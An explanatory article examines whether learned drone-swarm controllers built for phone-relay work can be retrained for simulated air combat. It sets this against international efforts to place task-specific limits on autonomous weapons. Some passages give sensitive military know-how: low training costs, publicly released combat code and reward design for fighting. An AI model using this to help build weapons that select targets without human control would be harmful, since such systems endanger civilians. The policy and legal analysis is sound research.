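# Drone swarm controllers that move from relay work to combat, and task-specific limits on autonomous weapons

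## What are a swarm controller and a task-specific limit?

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned aircraft that coordinate in flight, and a swarm controller is the software that decides how each one moves and acts. Swarms can do civilian work, such as restoring phone service after a disaster, and they can also carry weapons. Since 2013, governments have discussed limits on weapons that find and strike targets without a human operator. Many proposed limits are task-specific, meaning they depend on the task a system performs. Such limits are hard to apply when the same software can serve several tasks.

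Suppose a flood has knocked out the phone masts in a valley, and five drones hover above it to carry the signals instead. Engineers then train the same software design to fight five other drones. In a similar real case, described in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a controller design mainly for relay drones and also tried it in a simulated air battle. Whether a rule applies to such a change depends on which parts of the drones changed and which parts the rule covers.

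### How a swarm learns a task

A relay drone does the job of a phone mast. It picks up signals from phones within range and passes them on, sometimes through other drones, to a part of the network that still works. A phone out of range of every drone has no service, so the main decision is where the drones should hover. This is hard because the phones move with their owners, and a second drone over the same street is wasted. Fan and colleagues class the underlying placement problem as NP-hard, which in practice means that exact solutions take too long to compute when there are many drones and phones or the scene keeps changing.

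Human pilots cope badly with this too. *A Survey on UAV Control with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ekechi, Elfouly and colleagues, 2025) notes that several operators struggle to keep a group of drones from colliding, and that flying the whole group from a single controller gets more complicated with each aircraft added. Radio links to the ground also suffer from interference, delay and short range. A central computer could replace the pilots, but every drone would then depend on a link to that computer, and if the computer failed, the whole service would go down.

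A decentralised swarm has no central computer. Each drone runs its own copy of the controller and chooses its next move using its own sensor readings and messages from nearby drones. A drone senses only what is near it, which engineers call partial observability. One at the north end of the valley has no information about phones at the south end unless a message reaches it through its neighbours. *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments in which information relayed over several hops made learned controllers better at tasks such as flocking. The paper also proposed the same kind of controller for coverage, surveillance and mapping, so the hope of using one design for several jobs dates back to at least 2019.

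A drone's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A learned controller gets this rule through reinforcement learning, not from a person writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts. The designers choose how to calculate this score, which is called the reward. For the relay task, Fan and colleagues used the share of phones in range, minus a penalty for the distance between each phone and its nearest drone. If seven out of ten phones are in range, the first part of the reward is 0.7 at that instant, before any weighting.

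At the start of training, the simulated drones move more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm changes the policy slightly to make moves that led to better scores than expected more likely. Over many repetitions, the drones learn to spread out across the valley, although nobody programmed them to. Often all the drones use the same policy, but they still behave differently because each is in a different place and receives different information.

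Training can also use information that the drones will lack in flight. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), a second network, called the critic, is used only during training. It receives information about the whole scene and estimates how well the team is doing, which makes learning steadier.

### Architecture, weights, reward, sensors and payload

"The same system" can mean several different things, and much of the confusion about drones that change task comes from failing to distinguish these meanings.

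The policy in this kind of controller is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. The network's architecture determines which inputs it takes, how it combines them and what form the output takes. Researchers write a policy as π<sub>θ</sub>(a | o), the probability of taking action a after observing o. The architecture fixes the general form of π, and θ stands for the weights. The network does nothing useful until training has set the weights.

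The reward formula is used only during training, although its effects remain in the weights. The drone's sensors determine what the observation o can include. The payload is whatever the aircraft carries to do its job, such as a radio, a camera or an explosive charge.

In the flood example, the architecture stays the same when the swarm moves from relay work to an engagement task (finding opponents and using force against them). The layout that Fan and colleagues used accepts a list of nearby "entities" of any length, and an entry can describe a phone or a hostile aircraft. The reward has to change, because covering phones and hitting opponents are different goals, and training on the new reward produces new weights. The sensors will probably have to change too, since a receiver that locates phones is of little use against an aircraft that keeps radio silence. The drones also need a new payload,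 because a drone with only a radio can attack only by ramming its opponent. In a simulation, the sensor and payload changes need only more code, but on a real aircraft they take hardware, money and time.

### What makes a system an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. The three verbs come from the *Rolling text* (2025), an international draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). To identify a target is to recognise that something the sensors have detected fits the target's description. To select it is to choose that object to attack, and to engage it is to apply force to it.

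The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and works to protect people affected by armed conflict, uses a shorter version with two verbs, "select" and "engage". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how a person activates the weapon, which then applies force whenever sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

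Whether a system is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition depends very little on how advanced its controller is. A weapon needs no artificial intelligence to qualify. The ICRC counts landmines, which go off when someone or something comes near, as rudimentary autonomous weapons, even if they contain no software. The definition also requires autonomy in the use of force, so a weapon that only navigates by itself falls outside it. The relay swarm over the valley is therefore not an autonomous weapon, despite its learned coordination.

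Autonomous weapons already come under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here.

- Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
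- Precautions in attack oblige those responsible to do everything feasible to check the target, to keep civilian harm down, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These duties fall on people. A soldier who aims a rifle can apply them to a specific target, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has no specific target to assess. In the ICRC's view, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC argues that this is possible only under strict constraints on what the weapon may attack and the conditions in which it operates, and much of the case for task-specific limits depends on that argument.

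States discuss such limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons. In 2013 its member states first agreed to hold expert talks on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in the United Nations' meeting transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These elements are not a treaty, and at their conference in November the convention's 128 member states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

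### Four forms of task-specific limit

A task-specific limit permits or restricts a system based on the function it performs or the mission it was approved for. A weight cap on all drones is not task-specific, because it applies equally to drones that relay phone calls and drones that carry bombs. Task-specific limits take four forms, which differ in what they apply to.

A rule can define the systems it covers by their function. The CCW draft does this by covering only systems that can identify, select and engage targets, so it would cover the armed drones but not the relay drones. Such a rule could classify a system by what it is able to do (a capability test) or by what its makers designed it to do (a purpose test). The choice matters because the two tests may give different results for a swarm that changes task.

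**Limits on a mission.** These rules treat the weapon as lawful in principle but restrict each operation. The December 2025 draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake on its own. The five fighting drones, for example, might be allowed to engage only hostile aircraft, only over this valley, for one hour and at most five times. The draft would also have states ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the operation.

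The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes further on targets. It proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, because other objects can lose their military role between launch and strike. A civilian bus carrying soldiers, for example, may have gone back to carrying only civilians by the time the weapon reaches it. This kind of limit concerns how people use a finished weapon and does not address where its software came from.

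**Approval for a stated use.** Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to review whether using a new weapon would be lawful before they field it. Reviewers judge the weapon in its normal or expected circumstances of use, so their approval covers that use as well as the weapon itself. The ICRC holds that a modification that changes the weapon's function or effects calls for a new review. This scheme fits relay drones poorly because, if nobody regarded them as weapons, there may be no earlier review to reopen.

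**A supplier's terms of use.** A company that sells relay software can use a contract or licence to forbid customers from putting it in a weapon. This limit needs no agreement among states, and the supplier can word it as narrowly or broadly as it likes. But it binds only the customers who accept it, and an engineer who rebuilds an architecture from a published description will often not have accepted any terms.

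### Two meanings of "without redesign"

When engineers report that a controller moved to a new task without redesign, they may mean that its layout carried over or that its trained behaviour did, and the difference matters greatly for all of these limits.

Architecture reuse means training the same network layout from scratch for a new task. The engineers keep the form of π, write a new reward and let training find a new θ. They don't have to invent another layout that can handle scattered drones, patchy links and a changing number of neighbours. They still need a simulator for the new task, a reward that produces the behaviour they want, computing time, and people who know how to do all this. The result is one set of weights for carrying phone signals and another for fighting, and the success of both is no evidence that either could do the other's job.

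Policy transfer means taking the weights θ trained on one task and reusing them on another. In zero-shot transfer, the controller runs on the new task with no further training. In fine-tuning, the old weights are the starting point for more training on the new task. If zero-shot transfer from relay work to combat succeeded, the controller in a flood-relief drone would already be a combat controller, and the drone would lack only the sensors and the weapon.

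Fan and colleagues wrote that their framework transferred to the combat task "without architectural changes", meaning that the layout was reused. This is a weaker claim than saying that trained weights transferred, and it is easier for a regulator to deal with. Someone must still write a reward for combat and train new weights, and a rule can require a new review when that happens. Zero-shot transfer would involve no such step. The software would stay the same, and only a new payload, new sensors or a new order would mark the change of task. Fine-tuning does involve a training run that could be regulated, but the run could be short and cheap, and a buyer with access to the weights could do it without the original maker.

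## What did the relay-to-combat experiment show?

The experiment showed that one network layout can learn to position relay drones and can also learn to win more than half of its simulated air battles. It did not show that a controller trained for relay work can fight. The evidence on combat is also slim, with only three rows of results, all from battles against an unidentified opponent.

In a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, *Autonomous UAV positioning using multi-agent reinforcement learning with decentralized swarms*, Chen (2023) developed a controller design for drone swarms without a central computer and tested it on two simulated problems. In DroneConnect, drones act as relays to give mobile devices in a remote area a temporary network. In DroneCombat, one swarm fights another. Relay drones only cooperate, while combat drones cooperate with their own side and compete with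 the other. Chen presented the design as a general method from the start, with relay work and combat as two tests of it, so combat was not a late conversion of finished relay software.

In March 2026 Chen, Chen's adviser Matthew Caesar and colleagues at Illinois and Boeing published a paper that reported both the relay and combat tasks. This first version includes the phrase "without architectural changes". The revised version, *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment* (Fan, Shan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the relay task and drops the combat task. But the relay work was never purely civilian. The revised version's introduction lists battlefield surveillance alongside wildfire monitoring as situations where drones may fly beyond an operator's control range and have to coordinate among themselves.

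### How the controller turns observations into moves

Each drone has four numbers describing its own position and velocity in two dimensions, and a list of the entities within its sensing radius. In DroneConnect these entities are phones and other devices on the ground. Five numbers describe each one, two for its position relative to the drone, two for its velocity, and one for its straight-line distance. A phone 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the drone, moving east at one metre per second, becomes (30, 40, 1, 0, 50). A hostile aircraft with the same two-dimensional position and velocity would produce the same five numbers.

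A small neural network then turns the drone's own numbers into a longer list called an embedding. A second small network does the same for every entity, one at a time.

Treating the surroundings as a list of separate objects goes back at least to *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara, 2019). Many earlier controllers joined everything into one long row of numbers. The row needs a maximum length, so the designers must know in advance how many objects could ever appear. Its contents also depend on the order in which the objects are listed. If three drones have to cover three places, the order of the places doesn't matter, but a network fed one long row would have to learn that. Agarwal and colleagues avoided both problems by combining the objects through attention, and Fan and colleagues do the same.

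Attention, despite its name, is a weighted average. The network gives every entity a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to blend the entities into a single summary. The formula for the weight of entity l is

α<sub>l</sub> = exp(s<sub>l</sub>) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(s<sub>m</sub>), with s<sub>l</sub> = q · k<sub>l</sub> / √d

Here q (the "query") is a list of numbers calculated from the drone's own embedding, and k<sub>l</sub> (the "key") is a list of the same length calculated from the entity's embedding. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives a number that is large when the lists match well. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of each list, stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long. The sum in the denominator runs over every entity in sensing range.

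Suppose a drone senses two entities, with scores of 2 and 1. The exponentials are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the weights are 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73 and 2.72 / 10.11 ≈ 0.27. If a third entity with a score of 0 comes into range, its exponential is 1, and the weights become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network needs no new parts to include it. The network also calculates a third list for each entity, its "value", and uses the weights to combine these values into the summary. With two entities, the summary is 0.73 times the first value plus 0.27 times the second.

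Both tasks use the same formula, which is very general and doesn't depend on what the entities are. If the scores are 2 and 1, two phones get attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do two enemy drones. The tasks differ in how the scores are produced. Queries, keys and values come from multiplying embeddings by tables of numbers set during training, so these tables are part of the learned weights, θ, not the architecture. Relay training might produce tables that give a high score to a phone no drone is serving, while combat training might produce tables that favour the nearest attacker.

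The drone now joins its own embedding to the summary of its surroundings and sends the result to its neighbours. Each drone then applies attention again, this time over the other drones instead of the entities, to combine the messages it receives with its own embedding. The drones can repeat this exchange for several rounds. After one round, a drone has information from its immediate neighbours, and after two it also has some from their neighbours.

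In the later version, two drones count as neighbours, and can exchange messages, when the signal between them is at least ten times as strong as the noise. The simulator calculates this ratio from their distance and a random term representing obstacles and other disturbances. At every time step, each drone sends every neighbour a message of 64 numbers, and training determines what those numbers encode. There are ten steps per second, so if each number takes 32 bits, a link carries about 20 kilobits per second, far less than a video feed.

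The last part of the network turns the drone's final embedding into action probabilities, and the drone samples its next move from them. All the drones share this policy. The critic, which is used only during training, receives the positions of all drones and ground devices.

### The relay results

Fan and colleagues ran DroneConnect in a flat 100 by 100 square for 200 time steps per episode, and averaged the results over three training runs with different random starting points. The later version gives the distances in metres and sets each step at a tenth of a second, so an episode is a 20-second flight over an area not much larger than a football pitch. This is enough to compare controllers, but the area is much smaller than a flooded valley.

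The drones move by choosing a force in each of the two directions. The distance penalty in their reward helps them learn early in training, when a drone may have no phone in range, because moving closer to one still improves the score.

The paper tests the controller with limits on sensing and communication. The drones can sense either the whole scene or only what lies within their sensing radius, and they can exchange messages either with the whole team or only with drones in radio range. In the hardest setting, which restricts both, five drones serving ten devices achieved an average coverage of 0.74, so between seven and eight devices typically had service.

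Fan and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the design to see how much each one contributed. Coverage was 0.65 without messages between drones and 0.63 without attention over entities. Each part had increased coverage by about one device in ten.

Fan and colleagues compare their controller with a conventional optimiser that works offline, with information about the whole scene, and picks the best drone positions from a grid of candidates for one static snapshot at a time. No real swarm could run this way, because the drones lack the information the optimiser needs. The optimiser gives an approximate upper limit on performance, and Fan and colleagues call their controller "competitive" with it.

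The later version revises relay coverage under restricted sensing and communication to 0.76, against 0.68 for MAPPO, a widely used method for training teams of agents with a central critic. Fan and colleagues describe this as a gain of about 12%, which is correct as a ratio, but the difference is again a little less than one in ten devices. The two ablations are comparable with the earlier figure of 0.74 rather than with 0.76, because the two versions of the paper report these results separately.

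The relay evidence is reasonably solid for a simulation study, but the combat evidence is much weaker. The relay experiments include a sensible baseline, an approximate upper limit and tests of the individual parts, and they show a moderate, believable advantage.

### The combat results

DroneCombat sets five drones against five. Drones can eliminate each other, and a sample episode in the first version has one team as attackers and the other as defenders. Fan and colleagues wrote that they "briefly report" these results and "leave detailed study to future work". The results compare the full controller with two simpler ones:

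| Controller | Win rate | Average length of a battle, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 140 ± 18 |
| Without messages | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 168 ± 22 |
| Independent agents | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 175 ± 25 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over three training runs. Independent agents learn separately, without the shared critic, and treat their teammates as part of the environment.

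Messages seem to help in battle as they do in relay work. The gap between 0.62 and 0.49 is about three and a half times its standard error, the amount such a gap would typically vary by chance. Three runs give only a crude estimate of that variation, but the gap is probably real. The difference in battle length, 28 steps with a standard error of about 16, is less certain.

It is much harder to tell how well the drones fight, because Fan and colleagues do not say how the opposing team was controlled. It could have followed a fixed script, moved at random, or learned alongside the team under test. Winning 62% of battles would be a poor result against drones that move at random, but a good one against a well-trained team with the same speed and weapons.

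The missing information about the opponent also affects the comparison between the three controllers. If all of them faced the same fixed team, their results can be compared directly. If each controller's opponents learned alongside it, the three rows come from battles against three different teams, and part of the gap could come from weaker or stronger opposition. Chen's abstract describes two swarms opposing each other "autonomously" and reports that complex behaviours emerged, which is consistent with both teams learning but does not prove it.

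The table also has no results for a controller without entity attention, so the contribution of that part is known only for relay work, and none for a controller designed specifically for combat. The full design beat two weaker variants, which is evidence that it can learn to fight somewhat better when drones share information. The table doesn't show how well the design fights compared with what a weapons developer would otherwise use.

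### What changed between the two tasks

The phrase "without architectural changes" suggests that very little had to change. These are the differences between the two tasks:

| | DroneConnect | DroneCombat |
|---|---|---|
| Network layout | Attention over entities, then messages between neighbours | The same, except for the output |
| What the drones respond to | Devices on the ground | An opposing team of drones |
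| Action | Two numbers, for force in each direction | Three numbers, with rotation added |
| Reward | Share of devices in range, minus a distance penalty | A new reward for combat |
| Measure of success | Average coverage | Share of battles won |

A relay drone's heading doesn't matter, so it needs only two force commands. A combat drone has to aim its weapon, so the last layer of its network needs a third output, which turns the drone to set the direction of fire. The trained relay policy had no such output and could not have run in DroneCombat unchanged. If the layer before the last holds 64 numbers, each output needs 64 weights, leaving aside a constant or two. The relay network then has 128 weights in its last layer and the combat network has 192, and relay training provides no values for the extra 64.

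Strictly speaking, the architecture did change, because the last layer gained one output. Everything before that layer stayed the same, and that is the part Fan and colleagues present as their contribution. An engineer can add an output in a few minutes, so the design is no less reusable. But the result doesn't show a finished relay controller winning a battle without modification.

The new reward matters more because it requires new weights and also makes the old critic useless. A critic trained on DroneConnect estimates future phone coverage, which doesn't indicate whether a manoeuvre will win a fight. Combat training needs a critic that has learned to predict the combat reward.

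The encoders and attention tables in the middle of the network could in principle have kept their relay values as a starting point for combat training, with only the last layer and the critic starting from scratch. That would be fine-tuning, a much stronger result than architecture reuse. The first version of the paper does not report that anyone did this. Chen's abstract comes closest, stating that the fixed-size summary of the surroundings makes efficient transfer learning "feasible", but it describes no experiment that moved relay-trained weights into combat. "Feasible" here means that the pieces would fit together, since a network that condenses any number of objects into a summary of one size can accept a new scene without changing shape. Other studies of transfer would have to test whether the relay-trained weights help in combat.

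Relay training teaches drones to spread out and to stay close to moving objects, and both habits might help in pursuit. It could just as well teach them to hover over an opponent, directly in its line of fire. Without a test, there is little reason to prefer either guess.

Fan and colleagues tested one kind of policy transfer within the relay task. They ran a trained relay policy with other team sizes without further training (zero-shot transfer), and coverage ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. This works because all drones share one policy and the attention formula accepts lists of different lengths, so no weight is tied to a particular drone or phone.

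Those tests vary the number of phones on the ground as well as the number of drones, so the range of scores doesn't isolate the effect of team size. Coverage should rise when drones are added and fall when phones are added. A score of 0.82 in one test and 0.70 in another could reflect an easier ratio of drones to phones, a policy that copes better with some team sizes, or both. The tests do show that the policy keeps working in teams it never trained with.

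Moving a relay drone to a larger team is also a much smaller step than moving it from relay work to combat. In the larger team, the drone has the same sensors, the same two force commands and the same goal. In DroneCombat, it has a different goal, one more thing to control, and opponents. Success in larger relay teams is therefore weak evidence that a controller will transfer to combat.

The three numbers in the combat action control movement and rotation, but Fan and colleagues list no command to fire. The simulator might shoot automatically whenever an opponent is in front of a drone, or the description might omit the trigger. If the shooting is automatic, the learned policy only manoeuvres and aims, and a fixed rule outside the network fires the weapon. A developer could write such a rule in a few lines of code, so needing one would not make the weapon much harder to build, but it would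 affect which component a regulator would have to inspect.

The experiment also provides little evidence about identifying targets, the first of the three steps in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The network learns to outmanoeuvre a known opponent in a battle between two teams of drones, with none of the civilians, surrendering soldiers or passing aircraft that a lawful weapon would need to distinguish from targets. In the relay task, the simulator supplies each object's position and velocity, so the network does not have to identify objects from camera images or radar echoes.

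### An earlier battle with almost the same design

Researchers had already moved from cooperative positioning to combat by 2020, using a closely related network. *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020) drew on the 2019 design by Agarwal and colleagues, who included Katia Sycara. The 2019 network steered simulated robots towards landmarks, into regular polygons and into evenly spaced lines. Its first attention stage combined information about landmarks, and its second combined messages from teammates. In the 2020 network, the first stage combined information about opponents instead.

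Deka and Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University trained this network in a simulated battle called FortAttack. The US military research agency DARPA funded the work. Five guards defend a fort against five attackers, and every agent can fire a laser that kills an opponent in its path. The attackers win if any of them reaches the fort, and the guards win if they kill all the attackers or hold them off until time runs out.

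The first version of Fan and colleagues' paper cites the 2019 paper but not FortAttack, although DroneCombat closely resembles FortAttack. Both pit five attackers against five defenders and use a network with two stages of attention. However, FortAttack's agents can observe everyone on the field and choose from a short list of moves, while Fan and colleagues built their framework around limited sensing and patchy radio links and let drones choose any amount of force. Still, the basic finding that this family of networks can learn both to cover places and to fight was about six years old when Fan and colleagues' paper appeared.

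FortAttack also gives a better picture of what combat training involves, because Deka and Sycara describe the opponents. Both teams learned at the same time, and nobody programmed their tactics. The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort, and the attackers responded by going round the sides. When the guards spread out to stop them, the attackers sent most of their team up the right while one held back on the left. The guards fired at the larger group, and the single attacker slipped through. The guards then learned to cover a wider area.

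The attention weights show the decoy tactic. At first, one guard's network gave all the distant attackers similar, low weights. As one attacker advanced on the right, its weight rose. The attacker on the left received a large weight only when it was already close to the fort, too late for the guard to stop it. The network calculated these weights as in the example with scores of 2 and 1, using parameters trained on a battle.

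Because each side kept adapting to the other, the guards' average reward rose and fell during training instead of climbing steadily. When Deka and Sycara later trained the guards against a mixture of the attackers' earlier strategies, the reward kept rising. The missing description of the opponent in DroneCombat is therefore a serious omission. If both teams were learning, the 0.62 figure could depend heavily on when training stopped.

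Deka and Sycara reused a layout but still had to design a reward, which has nine parts. Guards lose points for leaving the fort and gain them for returning, attackers gain a little for moving closer, and both sides gain points for hitting an opponent and lose them for being hit. Both sides also lose points for missed shots, and Deka and Sycara made this penalty larger for the attackers because otherwise the attackers always won. Someone had to notice that imbalance by watching the battles and then correct it. Anyone who retrains a relay design for combat can expect similar work, and the relay reward would not help with it.

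Training required little computing power. In FortAttack, it took one to two days on an ordinary laptop with a consumer graphics card. The relay training in the later version by Fan and colleagues ran for two million time steps, equal to about 56 hours of simulated flight, which a simulator can usually run much faster than real time. At this scale, a small group would have enough computing power to train such a network from scratch. Building a realistic simulator and getting the trained network to work on real aircraft are more likely obstacles.

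Deka and Sycara also published their code. Since 2020, anyone who wanted a combat controller of this kind has therefore been able to start with a network and a reward already set up for fighting, which is more direct than starting with a relay swarm.

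## Can a policy trained for relay work fight without retraining?

A policy trained for relay work almost certainly cannot fight without retraining. The relay policy that Fan and colleagues trained has no output for aiming, and nobody appears to have published a test of relay-trained weights in combat. Research on teams of learning agents partly shows how much of the relay training a developer could keep. Trained weights often carry over to a larger or smaller version of the same job, and one controller can handle several jobs if its training covered the skills they need. There is no good evidence that weights carry over from cooperating to fighting.

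### A ladder of reuse

A developer can reuse a controller in four ways, which differ in how much of the old work survives.

| Form of reuse | What carries over | What the new task still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture reuse | The network layout | A new reward and full training |
| Fine-tuning | The layout, with the trained weights as a starting point | A new reward and some further training |
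| Multi-task policy | One controller trained on several tasks | A command naming the task |
| Zero-shot transfer | The trained weights, unchanged | Nothing, if it works |

Each step down the table leaves less work for the person who changes the task and fewer events for a regulator to notice. A multi-task policy still requires that work, but earlier, because somebody must train or program the swarm to fight before it can switch to fighting on command.

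Researchers often use "task" in a narrower sense than a lawyer would, so claims about transfer need careful reading. *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes unseen tasks as ones with different numbers of agents and targets. In that sense, a controller that learned to fight with three soldiers in a computer game has transferred to a new task when it fights with seven, though both are the same task under a rule on autonomous weapons.

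### Training the same layout again

There is strong evidence that an architecture can be reused for different jobs, but it doesn't always learn the new one. Agarwal and colleagues trained their 2019 architecture separately for three jobs in which robots had to cover landmarks (one robot to each), form a polygon or form a line. With three robots and limited radio range, the teams succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts. With six robots, they succeeded in 100% of attempts at the polygon and the line but only 5% at the landmarks, the job that most resembles relay work.

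More recent relay research has run into a similar problem. In *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms*, Persson, Lidman and colleagues (2025) studied drones that carry a data package to a base station, passing it to one another on the way. Several of these researchers work for the arms manufacturer Saab or the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Two standard learning methods did about as well as a hand-designed rule with few drones, but they scaled badly as the team grew towards nine. The simulation was two-dimensional and gave every drone perfect information, so real conditions would have been harder.

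### Starting from trained weights

Fine-tuning can work when training from scratch fails. Agarwal and colleagues trained three robots on the landmark task and used the resulting weights to start training five robots, then seven, then ten. The team of ten reached 85% success with limited radio range, whereas a team of six trained from scratch had reached only 5%.

The amount of training varied a lot from step to step. The original training with three robots took 1,100 updates to the network. Fine-tuning for five robots took another 3,700, more than three times as many, while going from five to seven took only 50. Each update used 4,096 time steps, so the move from three to five took about 15 million steps.

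Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *UPDeT*, found a much larger reduction in training steps in the war game StarCraft II. They trained a policy in battles of three soldiers against three, then moved the weights to five against five and seven against seven. They also tried the reverse, from seven to three. Fine-tuning took about a hundredth of the steps needed to train from scratch.

This worked because, when choosing an action, the network calculates a score for each enemy from that enemy's own entry in the list of observations. The score estimates how good it would be to attack that enemy. If a fourth enemy appears, the same weights produce a fourth score, so the network needs no new parts. When Hu and colleagues broke the link between each enemy and its attack action, the network did worse than an older design.

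A relay policy has never learned to score anything as a target, so this shortcut can't move it into combat. The hundredfold saving was for moving from one battle to another, so it doesn't apply to a move from relay work to combat.

### One controller for several missions

The most impressive recent result on multi-task swarms comes from Sun Yat-sen University in China. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, trained four specialist policies, for passing through obstacles, racing, holding a formation and tracking, and then froze their weights. They added a small network called a gate, which receives the drone's local observations and a command naming the task. The gate decides how much each specialist counts:

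π<sub>U</sub>(a | o, c) = Σ<sub>e</sub> G<sub>e</sub>(o, c) π<sub>e</sub>(a | o)

Here π<sub>e</sub>(a | o) is the probability that specialist e would take action a after observation o, c is the command, and G<sub>e</sub> is the weight the gate gives to that specialist. Suppose the obstacle specialist would brake with probability 0.6 and the racing specialist with probability 0.1. If the gate gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the drone brakes with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475. An action that no specialist takes has probability zero whatever the weights are, so the gate can blend existing skills but can't produce a new one such as aiming.

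The combined controller handled six types of mission, including patrol, exploration and flying in patterns, without further training. In simulated obstacle courses with 10 to 100 drones, it succeeded in 96% to 100% of runs and did as well as the corresponding specialist controller on every measure.

"Without further training" here means after training four specialists and a gate. For patrol and exploration, a separate planning program chose where the drones should go, and the learned policy only flew them there. None of the missions had an opponent. To add combat, a developer would have to train a combat specialist and probably the gate as well, but could keep the existing specialists unchanged. The swarm would then keep its civilian skills, which fine-tuning a single network for combat might overwrite.

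### Tasks outside the training set

Zero-shot transfer, meaning transfer without retraining, would matter most for task-specific limits, but it is also the least reliable kind. Agarwal and colleagues tested policies trained with five robots on teams of other sizes. With limited radio range, the landmark policy still succeeded 99% of the time with six robots and 74% with eight. With one extra robot, the polygon policy's success rate fell from 99% to 34%, and the line policy's from 99% to 45%. A likely reason is that an extra robot changes the polygon from a pentagon to a hexagon, while each robot in the landmark task still only has to find a free landmark.

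Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used four simulated environments: a robot warehouse, a food-gathering game, a puzzle about connecting points on a grid, and a simplified StarCraft battle. Policies trained on one task did poorly on other tasks from the same environment. Training on several tasks improved scores on unseen tasks by a factor of 3.2 on average, while adding more data from the same tasks helped much less.

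In the battles, the best method reached 89% of the score of a system trained directly on the test battle. In the warehouse, the best figure was 62%. But the test battles differed from the training battles only in the number of soldiers on each side. Hidaoui and colleagues did not test warehouse-trained policies in battle, and they leave transfer between environments to future work. They also tested only centralised controllers, in which one network chooses the whole team's moves, so the figures may not hold for drones that each choose their own.

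The same paper includes a proof that limits how badly a trained policy can do on a new task:

loss ≤ ε + 2L · d

The loss is the best possible total reward on the new task minus the total the policy collects. ε is the largest loss on the training tasks, d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and L measures how quickly total reward can change with distance.

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and each step counts 1% less than the one before, so no policy can collect more than 100 points. If the new task differs only in its reward, then L is 100 and d is the largest difference between the two rewards in any situation. With d = 0.05, the policy loses at most 10 points plus ε. With d = 0.5, the formula allows a loss of 100 points, which is the most any policy could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

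Relay work and combat are far apart on this measure because their rewards have nothing in common and the environment behaves differently when opponents shoot back. The proof also assumes that total reward changes smoothly from task to task, and Hidaoui and colleagues warn that this may fail when the structure of the task changes abruptly. This removes one possible reason to expect a relay policy to succeed in combat, though it doesn't prove that the policy would lose every battle.

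Other recent papers also give reason for caution. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) reports that an existing method for finding reusable skills fails when it has too few tasks to learn from. *Flying by Inference* (2026), a paper on planning for drone swarms, describes missions outside the training data as an open challenge for learned controllers.

### What relay work and fighting have in common

The rewards that Zhou and colleagues used offer a way to sort the skills into two groups. Some terms concern how drones move relative to each other, such as staying together, avoiding collisions and matching speed. These skills recur across missions, and a fighting swarm needs them as much as a relay swarm does. Other terms concern a drone and its surroundings, such as reaching a goal, and these depend more on the mission.

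Relay and combat swarms also have to divide the work. In Fan and colleagues' relay task, 12% of the phones with service were in range of more than one drone, compared with 19% without messages between drones. Communication therefore reduced duplicated effort.

Swarms in both jobs also have to cope with lost links and lost aircraft. The relay swarm's coverage fell by only two percentage points when drones could exchange messages only with others in radio range. Zhou and colleagues ran an exploration test with two groups of drones. When one drone failed in each group, the survivors still covered 98.2% of the area. When an entire group was lost, the other covered 91.1%.

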